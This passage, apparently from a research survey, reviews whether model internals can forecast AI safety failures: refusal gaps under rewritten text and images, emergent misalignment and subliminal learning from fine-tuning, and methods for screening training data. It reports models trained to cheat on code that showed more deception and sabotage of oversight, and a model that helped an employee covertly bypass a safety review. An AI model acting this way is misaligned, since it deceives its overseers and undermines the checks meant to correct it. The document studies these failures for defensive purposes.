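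*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) goes furthest in replacing tests of a model's behavior with measurements of its internals. Its method uses the geometry of the activations to classify cases as successful or failed transfer, without using the model's answers. These classifications become forecasts only when someone compares them with those answers. Other recent work, such as *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026), tries to repair a known gap by using neurons that languages share to decide what to train.

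### When the model understands but doesn't refuse

Natural languages differ in script, grammar and amount of text at once. Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*, avoided most of these differences by rewriting text with simple rules that a program can exactly reverse. They taught models to work with the rewritten text through fine-tuning or examples in the prompt, then tested them on ordinary tasks and harmful requests.

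The cleanest result is for Llama 3 8B, which was fine-tuned only on harmless rewritten text. It did about as well on rewritten tasks as on the originals, but it gave harmful answers to 40.3% of rewritten requests and 1.7% of ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Flash, which learned from examples in its prompt, lost at most 7.3 points on three standard benchmarks, while its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%. For a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, the rate rose from 13.3% to 74.3%, although its training data included some rewritten harmful examples. Gemini also became more likely to agree with users' mistaken views and to rely on stereotypes, so the problem isn't limited to refusal.

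These results suggest that a model's general similarity to English may not forecast refusal. A measure like retrieval mostly reflects whether a model represents the meaning of a sentence, and these models evidently understood the rewritten text well enough to do arithmetic problems in it.

Understanding less can even make a model look safer. Before GPT-4.1 mini learned the rewriting, it scored zero on the rewritten tasks and gave no harmful answers. As the researchers deleted more characters from the rewritten text, Llama's task scores fell sharply and its rate of harmful answers dropped from 64.3% to 0.7%. Harmful compliance therefore seems to peak between incomprehension and a full match with English, so a straight line like the one for toxicity can't fit it. With enough random insertions, however, Llama failed nearly every task but still gave harmful answers 36% of the time.

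Li, Sovrano and colleagues ran behavioral experiments and did not use the models' internals to predict or explain the gap. They leave open whether the models translate the text internally or learn a shallower mapping. Mismatched generalization, an idea from 2023, already implied that such a gap could occur.

### The distance between pictures and words

A vision-language model usually combines a language model with an image encoder. A small adapter turns the encoder's output into vectors that the language model can process like words. The combined model tends to refuse less reliably than the language model alone, even when the picture has nothing to do with the request. *VLM-Guard* (2025) demonstrates this effect with a blank image, which contains nothing harmful.

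Researchers had proposed that images shift a model's activations away from those that text produces, where its safety training took effect, and some had tried to shift them back. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*, asked whether models with a larger gap are less safe. At each layer, they compared the activations of image tokens and text tokens using the Fréchet distance

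$$\lVert \mu_v - \mu_t \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_v + \Sigma_t - 2(\Sigma_v \Sigma_t)^{1/2}\right)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of each group ($v$ for images, $t$ for text) and $\Sigma$ describes its spread. They summed the distances over all layers and took the logarithm.

Across five open models, this gap correlated at 0.71 with the rate of unsafe answers to 750 harmful prompts with pictures. The researchers also measured the gap earlier in training, after the adapter had learned to connect images with captions but before the model had learned to follow instructions about images. This earlier gap correlated at 0.78 with the finished model's unsafe rate.

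That is the right order for a forecast, because a developer could measure the gap long before the model was ready for a safety test. But with only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The result also concerns how severe a known weakness is in different models, so it is at best a weak extension.

Yang and colleagues got better evidence by penalizing the distance between image and text vectors while the adapter was learning, without using any safety examples. If the gap contributes to the failures, this should make the finished model safer, and unsafe rates on LLaVA, one of the models, fell by up to 16.3%. The gap is therefore probably a cause of the weakness, and reducing it is a useful repair. To forecast a failure in a new modality such as audio, someone would have to measure the gap before anyone had tested whether the model refuses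 spoken requests.

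## Can internals forecast what further training will do to a model's safety?

The effects of fine-tuning should be relatively easy to forecast, because the developer already has the model and the whole dataset and can run the data through the model before training. By contrast, nobody knows in advance what people will type into a chatbot. A warning before training is also valuable because removing bad examples is usually easier than repairing a finished model. Researchers have taken internal measurements before fine-tuning, at its first step, and after it ends. Earlier measurements give more useful forecasts, but those forecasts have been harder to get right.

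### A signal that rises before the tests fail

A few months after the discovery of emergent misalignment, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause inside GPT-4o. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and compared each feature's activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. From the 1,000 features whose activity rose most, they kept the ten that changed misalignment most when used to steer the model. They called the strongest the "toxic persona" feature because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. The rise in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models they studied from the aligned ones.

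The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in a dataset of 6,000. Models trained on insecure code first showed mild misalignment in tests when 75% of the examples were bad, and models trained on subtly wrong health advice first showed it at 25%. The toxic persona feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad examples, when the misalignment score was still 0%.

The internal signal rose before the tests showed any harm. But each mixture produced a separate model, so the models that failed at 25% or 75% were not later stages of the 5% models, and Wang and colleagues didn't show that the 5% models would ever do anything harmful. They could also read the signal only after fine-tuning, and they had chosen this feature because it was active in models they already knew to be misaligned. The signal measures a known problem more sensitively than their tests do, but it doesn't forecast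 what training will do.

Wang and colleagues' results on another model are a better reason to trust the signal. They trained it to cheat on coding problems, and it scored 0% on the main misalignment test even though the toxic persona feature had become more active. Other tests found more deception and more sabotage of oversight. The feature came from models trained on bad advice, so it had carried over to a related failure that the main test missed. They report this as an observation, though, not as a prediction they went on to check.

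They also repeated the first step of their search without the misalignment tests, comparing activity on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three features for sarcasm were among the 100 features whose activity rose most. Someone reading through those 100 might have become suspicious, but showing which ones mattered still required tests for the bad behavior. Wang and colleagues leave open whether their approach can identify misalignment before it appears.

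### Scoring the data before training

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, allow an earlier measurement. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or dishonesty. Researchers build it in the same way as a harmfulness direction, from responses that show the trait and responses that don't. Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that the further fine-tuning shifts a model along such a vector, the more of the trait the model shows. That correlation requires the finished model. For a forecast, they proposed running the training data through the original model and measuring how far the data already lies along the vector:

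$$P(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h(x_i, y_i)^\top v$$

Here $v$ is the persona vector, and $h(x_i, y_i)$ denotes the activations for the $i$-th of $n$ training examples, with prompt $x_i$ and answer $y_i$. The useful number is the difference between this score and that of a comparison dataset, such as correct answers to the same questions. Training makes a model more likely to produce answers like those in the data. If those answers come with activations typical of dishonesty, the trained model will probably have them more often.

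Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, tested this kind of screening on data with no harmful content. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6 27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, sorted into five levels of wrongness. The model gave misaligned answers to 4% of unrelated questions after training on mildly wrong mathematics, and to over 60% after training on the most wrong mathematics. The datasets' persona-vector scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism, measured before training, also rose with wrongness in all four subjects, so they would have ranked the datasets roughly correctly. Reading the datasets would have worked too, since the five levels came from another model's ratings of the text.

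Their second test was harder. They took 12 facts about current events and wrote two datasets around a false version of each. For one, they told a model to assert the falsehood and never admit it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the falsehood was true. Training on the first kind caused more misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. Yet the two kinds had similar persona scores, and both scored higher than matching true datasets on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness. The vectors distinguished false data from true data but didn't predict which false version would cause more misalignment.

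Text filters did worse. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any of the false datasets, and GPT-4o, prompted to look for harm, flagged at most 1.2%. Persona vectors can therefore help spot a problem that a content filter misses, even if they don't show how serious it is.

The model's beliefs were a better predictor of misalignment. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used a probe to measure how strongly each fine-tuned model still represented the true fact as truer than the falsehood it had learned to assert. Across the datasets that included an instruction to assert a falsehood, this measure correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers, excluding one outlier, a fact about Pluto. A developer can't take that measurement until training is over. In the experiment with wrong answers, however, the model's beliefs before training also predicted misalignment fairly well. The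 less the original model believed the answers, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in every subject. The researchers inferred those beliefs from the probabilities the model gave to multiple-choice answers, which doesn't require examining its activations.

There is good evidence that persona directions help cause emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, extracted a small set of these directions from Qwen2.5 14B before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing an equal number of random directions changed nothing. Removing the persona directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. A cause can still be a poor predictor, as it was for some jailbreaks and, here, for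 the two versions of each false fact.

### Simulating training by injection

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait and build a direction for it. *From Data to Behavior* describes a method that skips this step. It averages the original model's activations over the whole dataset and adds the average to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

$$\bar h^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}, \qquad \tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar h^{(l)}$$

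Here $h_i^{(l)}$ denotes the activations at layer $l$ for the last token of the $i$-th training example, $a^{(l)}$ denotes the activations for a test question, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the injection. The researchers use the model's answers under injection to predict its answers after fine-tuning.

They tested this on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that doesn't seem to mention it. For example, a model told to love pandas might write sequences of numbers, and another model trained on those numbers comes to prefer pandas. Reading the data doesn't help much in detecting this. GPT-4o found nothing suspicious even when the researchers explained subliminal learning to it and told it what to look for.

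The table gives the results for Qwen3 14B. The first four rows show how often the model named the target as its favorite animal, leader or place, and the remaining rows show how often it gave unsafe answers to 200 jailbreak prompts.

| Training data | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda preference | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| UK preference | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
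| Reagan preference | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York preference | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |
| Instructions that mention safety | 40.75% | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Instructions with no safety content | 40.75% | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 40.75% | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 40.75% | 44.85% | 45.40% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK are good. The one for Reagan has the right direction but the wrong size, and the one for New York is badly wrong. On the four safety datasets, the forecasts missed by 4.0 points on average, compared with 4.2 points for simply assuming that training would change nothing.

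These numbers are forecasts only if the researchers did not choose the strength $\alpha$ to match the real outcome. In the main text, they say they took the best result for strengths between 0 and 8, which could mean the result closest to that outcome. But in an appendix, they say they took the largest strength at which the model still wrote coherently and showed the trait most. The detailed results fit the appendix's rule. For instructions with no safety content, a strength of 1 gave 46.9%, which was closer to the real outcome than the figure they reported from a strength of 2.

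The forecasts probably weren't fitted to the outcomes, but a rule that looks for the strongest sign of a trait will nearly always forecast an increase, because the range of injection strengths includes zero, where the model gives its original answers. Seven of the eight real outcomes were increases, so getting the direction right in those cases is weak evidence. The exception was the preference for New York, which fell. Training on ordinary comparison data also nearly eliminated that preference, which suggests that the fine-tuning process caused the drop, rather than anything specific to the New York data. Injecting an average of the data can't show an effect of the fine-tuning process itself.

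The rule also limits how large a forecast can be. With Reagan data, the forecast stayed near 20% at a strength of 2, whether the average came from 4 examples or 128. At a strength of 3 it fell, because the model began to produce repetitive nonsense. The forecast therefore could not reach the real preference of 98.4%. The method takes little compute and may still be useful for flagging data that looks innocent, but its percentages are poor estimates of the real preference.

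The reason unsafe answers increased is also somewhat uncertain. For the instructions that mention safety, subtracting the average at a strength of 2 raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. This suggests that at least part of the effect came from disturbing the model. But injecting random activations lowered the rate, so disturbance can't be the whole explanation.

### Finding the examples that do the damage

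Another approach compares gradients, as *Who Bridges Safety?* does for languages. A harmless example can push the model toward harmful answers without resembling them if training on it would change the weights in much the same way as training on a harmful answer. Gradients come from inside the model, but they don't explain what any part of it does.

In 2024, Luxi He, Mengzhou Xia and Peter Henderson used this to investigate why harmless datasets weaken refusal. They scored each harmless example by

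$$g(z)\cdot g_{\text{harm}} - g(z)\cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

where $g(z)$ is the gradient for the example $z$, $g_{\text{harm}}$ comes from harmful requests with harmful answers, and $g_{\text{safe}}$ comes from the same requests with refusals. Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised the success rate of harmful requests to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples, according to Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*.

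This forecast meets most of the standards for a fair one. The scores came before the training, the test could easily have failed, and the random examples were a reasonable baseline. It extends a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that harmless data can weaken safety. The high-scoring examples included an unusual number of lists, bullet points and mathematics questions, which few readers would have identified as dangerous.

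Reddy and colleagues made the method fast enough for a full training set. They computed gradients only in the last four blocks of the model's layers and compressed them heavily, so they could process all 939,343 examples of the public Tulu 3 dataset in about an hour on eight GPUs. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This cut the success rate of attacks with optimized strings by up to 22% compared with training on the full dataset, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. It also worked better than having a language model judge which examples to remove, which makes it one of the few cases where an internal measurement beat a method that reads the data.

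The result shows which examples to remove, but it doesn't forecast how unsafe a model will become. The experiment on emergent misalignment was also more of an explanation after the fact, because the harmful answers used for comparison came from models that had already become misaligned. In that experiment, gradients separated insecure code from secure code with an AUROC of 0.865 in a Mistral model and 0.604 in a Qwen model.

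### Which questions will go wrong?

A fine-tuned model with emergent misalignment may answer one innocent question maliciously and another normally. Nadaf used the first training step to forecast where the misalignment would appear. For each of 75 groups of related prompts, Nadaf estimated how far that step would shift the model's preference from an aligned answer to a misaligned one. These forecasts correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the actual shifts after up to 375 steps of training.

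But the forecast mostly reflected how easily training of any kind moves the answers to a given question. The first training step on ordinary, harmless chat pushed toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first step on insecure code did, so a developer using the measure to compare datasets would have worried more about the harmless chat. Insecure code scored slightly worse on the measure than the same code presented as teaching material, but the models' answers didn't support this ranking. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the teaching version 4.5% to 8.0%. Rates this low are hard to compare, and Nadaf tested only one model.

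Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to forecast the scores of individual questions from activations recorded before fine-tuning. They used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice. The test questions were either 320 harmful prompts or 1,414 ordinary user questions, and a judge model scored the answers for harmlessness from 0 to 100. For each question, the researchers took the activations $a_i$ from the model before fine-tuning and computed the squared projections

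$$z_{ij} = (a_i^\top d_j)^2$$

onto 150 random directions $d_j$. They then fitted a lasso, a form of linear regression that discards predictors that contribute little, to forecast the score of question $i$ after fine-tuning.

The forecasts explained between 22% and 52% of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fitting. In the best case, always guessing the average gave a typical error of 24.1 points, and the forecasts reduced it to 16.4. In the worst case, they reduced it only from 24.0 to 20.8. When the researchers shuffled the scores, the forecasts explained none of the variance, which suggests the relationship is not due to chance.

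However, the regression needs scores from the fine-tuned model, so a developer has to train the model and test it on many questions before forecasting its scores on the others. By then it would be easier to ask the remaining questions too. The method also can't be used to compare datasets before training. Luo and colleagues' readout for jailbreaks also had to be trained on outcomes before it could extract useful information from activations.

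Guessing the average is also a weak baseline. A question's activations represent its subject, and some subjects are more likely to bring out harmful answers. A regression on the words of the questions might have done as well, but Zhang and colleagues didn't report one. They did compare the fine-tuned models' scores with those of the pretrained-only versions on the same questions. The two sets of scores correlated at about 0.3 on average, which explains roughly 9% of the variance, so the activations were more informative than that measure of behavior.

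A second finding may be more useful before training because it relies on a measurement that doesn't require the fine-tuned model. Zhang and colleagues measured how much of each test question's activations lay in the space that the training prompts' activations mainly occupy. Where the overlap was greater, fine-tuning tended to shift the question's activations in the same way as the training prompts'. In a middle layer, the overlap explained 84% of the variance in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. The researchers used the overlap to explain changes in activations, which don't necessarily lead to harmful answers.

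### What the Dolci preferences taught

The strongest example from a realistic training set concerns preference data. After a model has learned from example answers, developers often show it pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected, and train it to favor the chosen ones. In theory, the best possible result of this training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

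where $\pi_0$ is the model before training, $r$ is the reward that the preferences imply, and $\beta$ controls how far the model may move. Anything that consistently distinguishes chosen from rejected answers adds to the reward, whether or not anyone meant to teach it.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, used sparse autoencoder features to list those distinctions before training. They took pairs of chosen and rejected answers from Dolci, a public dataset used to train the open Olmo 3 models, and ran them through a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had not yet had preference training. They then grouped features that tended to be active together. For each topic, they calculated how much more often a group appeared in chosen answers than in rejected ones. They subtracted the same difference for all other topics, because chosen answers may be longer and so activate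 more features of every kind. They kept only results that had the same direction in both halves of the data.

On prompts from Dolci, differences in the data explained 90% of the variance in how much each group of features changed in the model's own answers after training. That is impressive, but the prompts came from the training set, and both the forecast and the outcome measure feature activity. The result shows that the features predicted what the model would learn, but it doesn't show that the model became less safe.

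Bhalla and colleagues found that Dolci's chosen answers complied with some unsafe requests, and inferred that training on Dolci would weaken the model's safeguards. They then ran standard safety tests, including a collection of harmful requests called HarmBench, on the model before and after preference training, and found that it had become worse at refusing harmful requests. The same thing happened in a larger Llama model and two Olmo models. Preference training also made the models refuse fewer harmless requests, so it seems to have made them more compliant in general.

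Bhalla and colleagues report that they used the features to predict that training would change refusal, then ran safety tests to check. The main text gives no dates, preregistration or forecast fixed in advance, so readers can't confirm that order from it. The forecast gave the direction of the change but not its size. The researchers also presented the most interesting and egregious of their findings, so it's unclear how many other predicted behaviors failed to appear.

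Even so, this is probably the best example so far of using a model's internals to predict that training on a dataset developers actually use would make it less safe. It counts as an extension because people already knew that fine-tuning data can weaken refusal. A follow-up experiment supports the explanation. When the researchers adjusted the training reward using internal measurements of refusal, the models refused harmful requests more often and kept much of the improvement in their other abilities.

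A second version of the method was used to identify changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. It was less accurate overall, explaining 58% of the variance, but it predicted some odd behaviors that few people would have thought to test for. The features suggested that training on Dolci would make the model more likely to flatter users who had speculative ideas about physics, add web links to answers on sensitive topics, write questionable fan fiction, and recognize which benchmark a question came from. All four behaviors became more common after training. Nearly all of the links were invented, which could be a problem for someone looking for help.

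The physics example shows that a narrow forecast can be more useful than a broad test. The model already scored high on general tests of sycophancy before preference training, and its scores changed only slightly afterwards, so those tests would probably have missed the new habit. These four cases come closer to advance discovery than the loss of refusal does. But flattery and invented links were already known faults of language models, and the new information was where they would appear.

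Bhalla and colleagues didn't compare their features with a language model that simply read the pairs. Compliance with an unsafe request is visible in the text, so a careful reader could have found it too. Features may be better at finding a pattern that affects one example in a thousand, but that hasn't been tested.

### Reading the data instead

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the effects of fine-tuning can be predicted by reading. Its benchmark has over 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase a given fault, such as deception or sycophancy. The questions cover 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 faults. An increase counts only if it also exceeds the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model.

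Frontier models forecast poorly when given only a description of the model and the fault and part of the data, with AUROCs from 0.48 to 0.65. The models due for fine-tuning scored 0.448, slightly worse than chance, when they forecast their own behavior.

Chen and colleagues did better by splitting the problem into steps. An AI agent searches the dataset and reports anything in it that might corrupt a model. A second step rates how coherently the data pushes toward the specific fault, and how strongly it pushes toward any fault. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the fault appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs and how often the model already shows it. This system reached an AUROC of 0.801 on 426 test questions. The five most capable models were kept for the test, along with datasets not used to fit the regression, so the task resembled forecasting for a new and stronger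 model.

Its probabilities were also fairly accurate. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the fault appears, 0 if it doesn't), was 0.134. The fault appeared in about 22% of the test questions, so always answering 22% would have scored about 0.17.

The regression relied almost entirely on the rating for how strongly the data pushes toward any fault. This makes sense if emergent misalignment is a broad change of character, but it also means the system is mainly measuring how bad a dataset is. The researchers put flaws in many of the benchmark's datasets, which probably makes those datasets easier to rate than ordinary data. Much harder tests would be subliminal data, in which GPT-4o saw nothing wrong, and the false facts of Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, where two harmless-looking versions of a claim did different amounts of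 damage.

The outcomes were also only a proxy for behavior. Chen and colleagues measured each fault with 200 multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a sycophantic answer from a list of four may not flatter people in conversation. This became a problem when they used the forecasts to filter training data. On 1,000 examples from UltraChat, a real collection of conversations, their filter had the smallest rise in misaligned multiple-choice answers, or tied for it, in all four models. They then audited GPT-4.1 with Petri, an automated tool that holds long conversations with a model to draw out bad behavior. The score for concerning behavior rose by 0.09 with their filter and 0.13 without it, but the error bars overlapped, so the benefit is unclear.

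None of this shows whether reading the data works better than measuring activations, because the methods were tested on different tasks. Chen and colleagues say they couldn't run the injection method from *From Data to Behavior* because much of their test set consists of proprietary models, whose activations are unavailable. But four of their five test models, from DeepSeek, Nvidia and Qwen, have public weights. Someone could therefore run injection or persona vectors on most of the same questions to test whether activations add anything to a careful reading of the data.

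## Do internals predict behavior on new inputs better than behavior itself does?

Several groups have tested how well measurements of a finished model's internals predict its behavior on new inputs, often comparing them with predictions from behavior alone. Their results conflict. Internal measurements predicted behavior well when the researchers already knew roughly what to look for, but they did not improve predictions in a large test on behavior from ordinary conversations.

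### Two rules that fit the same training data

Li and colleagues, who wanted engineering tolerances for AI models, built a miniature version of the problem. They trained 270 small transformers, the kind of network behind modern language models, to label strings of brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted all the training examples. Under the equal-count rule, a string is true if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. Under the nested rule, each closing bracket must also have an earlier opening bracket to match. If $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ are the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$, the nested rule requires

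$$o(n) = c(n) \quad \text{and} \quad o(j) \ge c(j) \ \text{ for every } j$$

while the equal-count rule requires only the first condition.

| String | Equal-count rule | Nested rule | Where the models met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | True | True | Training |
| `())))(` | False | False | Training |
| `())(()` | True | False | Only in the final test |

Safety training can leave the same ambiguity. If nearly all the harmful requests in the training data are in English, "refuse harmful requests" and "refuse harmful requests in English" fit the data equally well. A model's refusals in English don't show which rule it learned.

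All 270 models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they gave different answers on 1,000 strings of the third kind. Some followed the equal-count rule and others tended toward the nested rule. Another 18, all with a single layer, classified these strings by the first bracket alone. They can't have done the same with familiar strings, because that would misclassify many of them.

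Li and colleagues then tried to predict each model's rule from its attention on familiar strings alone. They reasoned that a model using the nested rule would keep track of violations, or positions where more brackets have closed than opened. They looked for attention heads that separated violations from other positions in at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nested rule on the new strings. The method missed about a third of the models that followed the nested rule.

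Two training settings, the number of layers and the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), strongly affected which rule a model learned. On models left out of the fitting, a simpler forecast from the training settings had an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the forecast from attention heads. But when the left-out models also had a combination of settings that was absent from the fitting data, the AUROC fell to 0.54 for the settings and 0.73 for the attention heads. A developer with a new kind of model is closer to the second situation.

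The approach also worked, slightly less well, on 79 models that learned to turn English statements into questions. Their training data was consistent with two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or moving the main clause's auxiliary, but the rules give different results for sentences like "My dog who doesn't sing does dance". Having an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted that a model would follow the second rule, with an AUROC of 0.76.

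### Heads that work against the rule they predict

To test whether the bracket models needed these heads, Li and colleagues forced all attention to spread evenly over the string. Models with heads that always attended to violations then followed the nested rule less. But most of the predictive heads were of another type, called sign-matching, which attends to violations if the string's last position is a violation and to the other positions if it isn't. Models that had sign-matching heads on the new strings followed the nested rule more when their attention was spread evenly. These heads were therefore interfering with the rule, even though their presence was a good sign that a model had learned it.

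Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads are either a by-product of learning the rule or parts that malfunction on new strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the predictive heads changed almost nothing.

The heads didn't reliably keep their roles either. On the new strings, 25% of the heads that had been sign-matching on familiar ones consistently attended to violations instead. Every new string ends with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a head that kept its pattern would have attended to the other positions. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on new ones, and the two effects correlated at only 0.24. An ablation on familiar data is therefore a poor guide to what the same part will do after a distribution shift. This is a problem for the accounts of refusal, because their evidence comes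 largely from such interventions on fairly ordinary requests.

The experiment also had the advantage of hundreds of comparable models and a short list of the rules they might have learned, and a developer usually has neither.

### Checking whether a known mechanism still runs

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) focuses much more on causes. It tests, mainly on Llama 3 8B, whether the parts a model uses to answer familiar questions correctly can be used to predict which unfamiliar questions it will get right.

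In one of their five tasks, the model has to say whether a price lies between two limits. A sensible method first works out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. Earlier research had proposed and tested such a method, and an automated search can locate its intermediate results in the activations. The researchers' main technique, counterfactual simulation, uses these locations to test a new question, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars. It copies an intermediate result from the new question into several reference questions that the model answers correctly. If the model is still using its usual method, the copied result should change the reference answers in a predictable way. With $k$ reference questions, the score for a new question $x$ is

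$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i(x) = y_i^*(x)\big]$$

where $\hat y_i(x)$ is the model's answer to reference question $i$ after the copying, $y_i^*(x)$ is the answer that the method implies, and the bracket counts 1 when they agree. A high score predicts a correct answer to $x$.

The second technique, value probing, takes less compute. It trains a classifier to read the intermediate result from the same activations and uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the activations for a new question fall between the usual values, the model will probably answer incorrectly.

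The table compares counterfactual simulation with two other methods on one shift from each task. The first uses the probability the model gives its own answer, in whichever version worked best. The second is a probe on the last token of the prompt, a common choice that doesn't require knowing what causes the answer. Each number is an AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Task and shift | Model's confidence | Ordinary probe | Counterfactual simulation |
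|---|---|---|---|
| Price between two limits; new currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Working out which of two people a sentence refers to; names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Recalling facts; different worked examples | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam; distracting text | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction; longer prompt | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.860 |

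Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 shifts, and it raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing usually did worse. On familiar price questions, the ordinary probe had a higher AUROC than counterfactual simulation (0.955 compared with 0.907), but it lost most of its predictive power when the currency changed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports a similar drop in performance for probes that estimate a model's uncertainty. With one exception, none of them beat the model's own output probabilities on shifted data.

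Huang and colleagues conclude that causal features make the most robust predictors. This only seems to contradict the result for the sign-matching heads, because the two studies compared different things. Li and colleagues compared many models, and a by-product of learning a rule can identify the models that learned it. Huang and colleagues compared many questions put to one model, where a feature that plays no part in producing the answer is unlikely to change when the answer goes wrong.

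These methods predict whether an answer is correct, not whether it is safe. A wrong answer often looks like a right one, so a score that separates them is useful even after the model has replied. A refusal is usually obvious from the reply, and counterfactual simulation has to run the new question through the model anyway, so a developer worried about refusal could read the answer instead. The method also requires a known mechanism, and its lead was small on the exam questions, where researchers knew little beyond how models handle a multiple-choice format. Predicting refusal would require knowing how the internal signal affects the reply too, since a harmfulness score can rank successful attacks in the wrong order.

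### When the model's own uncertainty does as well

De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*. They gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. The median model solved 87.4% of the sums in digits but 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

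For each model, the researchers identified the 1% of internal units that contributed most to its answers in digits, which they call the numeric circuit. They measured how much the model used the same units for sums in words. Across the 13 models, those with greater overlap were more accurate in English (a correlation of 0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. Models were also more likely to answer an individual sum correctly when they used the numeric circuit more.

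On Llama 3.1 8B, they compared this measure with the entropy of the model's output, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. In English, the circuit measure explained 11.0% of the variance in correctness and entropy explained 11.9%. Entropy explained clearly more in Spanish (20.4% versus 5.3%) and Italian (11.1% versus 6.0%). The circuit measure did at least as well as probes trained on labeled sums, and it added some information that entropy lacked. But if only one of the two measures can be used, entropy is the better choice, and it doesn't require looking inside the model.

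Failure was easier to predict than success. When a sum barely engaged the numeric circuit, the model almost always got it wrong, but it could also get a sum wrong when the circuit was strongly engaged. Refusal may be similar. If a harmful request in another language didn't engage the parts of the model that produce refusal in English, a developer would have good reason to expect the model not to refuse, but strong engagement wouldn't guarantee a refusal.

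Other attempts are at an earlier stage. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) proposes ranking models by circuits found on familiar data alone, partly because the similarity of a model's representations correlates only inconsistently with its accuracy on shifted data. The same inconsistency appeared in the attempts to forecast safety from a language's similarity to English. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to predict whether a model that solved an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. On a small sample, the organizers' probe reached 58% and a classifier based on the model's confidence while reasoning reached 69%, but both figures are very uncertain.

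### A test on ordinary conversations

These experiments mostly used tasks with clear right answers. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied odd behavior that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An AI investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, flags unexpected behavior, then edits the prompt and reruns the model to see which edits make the behavior appear or disappear.

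In 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B misread a short piece of code that picks a random number, wrongly treating the parameter called "max" as the upper limit of the result. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 responses. In a case more relevant to safety, a model helped an employee covertly bypass a safety review, and the investigator traced this to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

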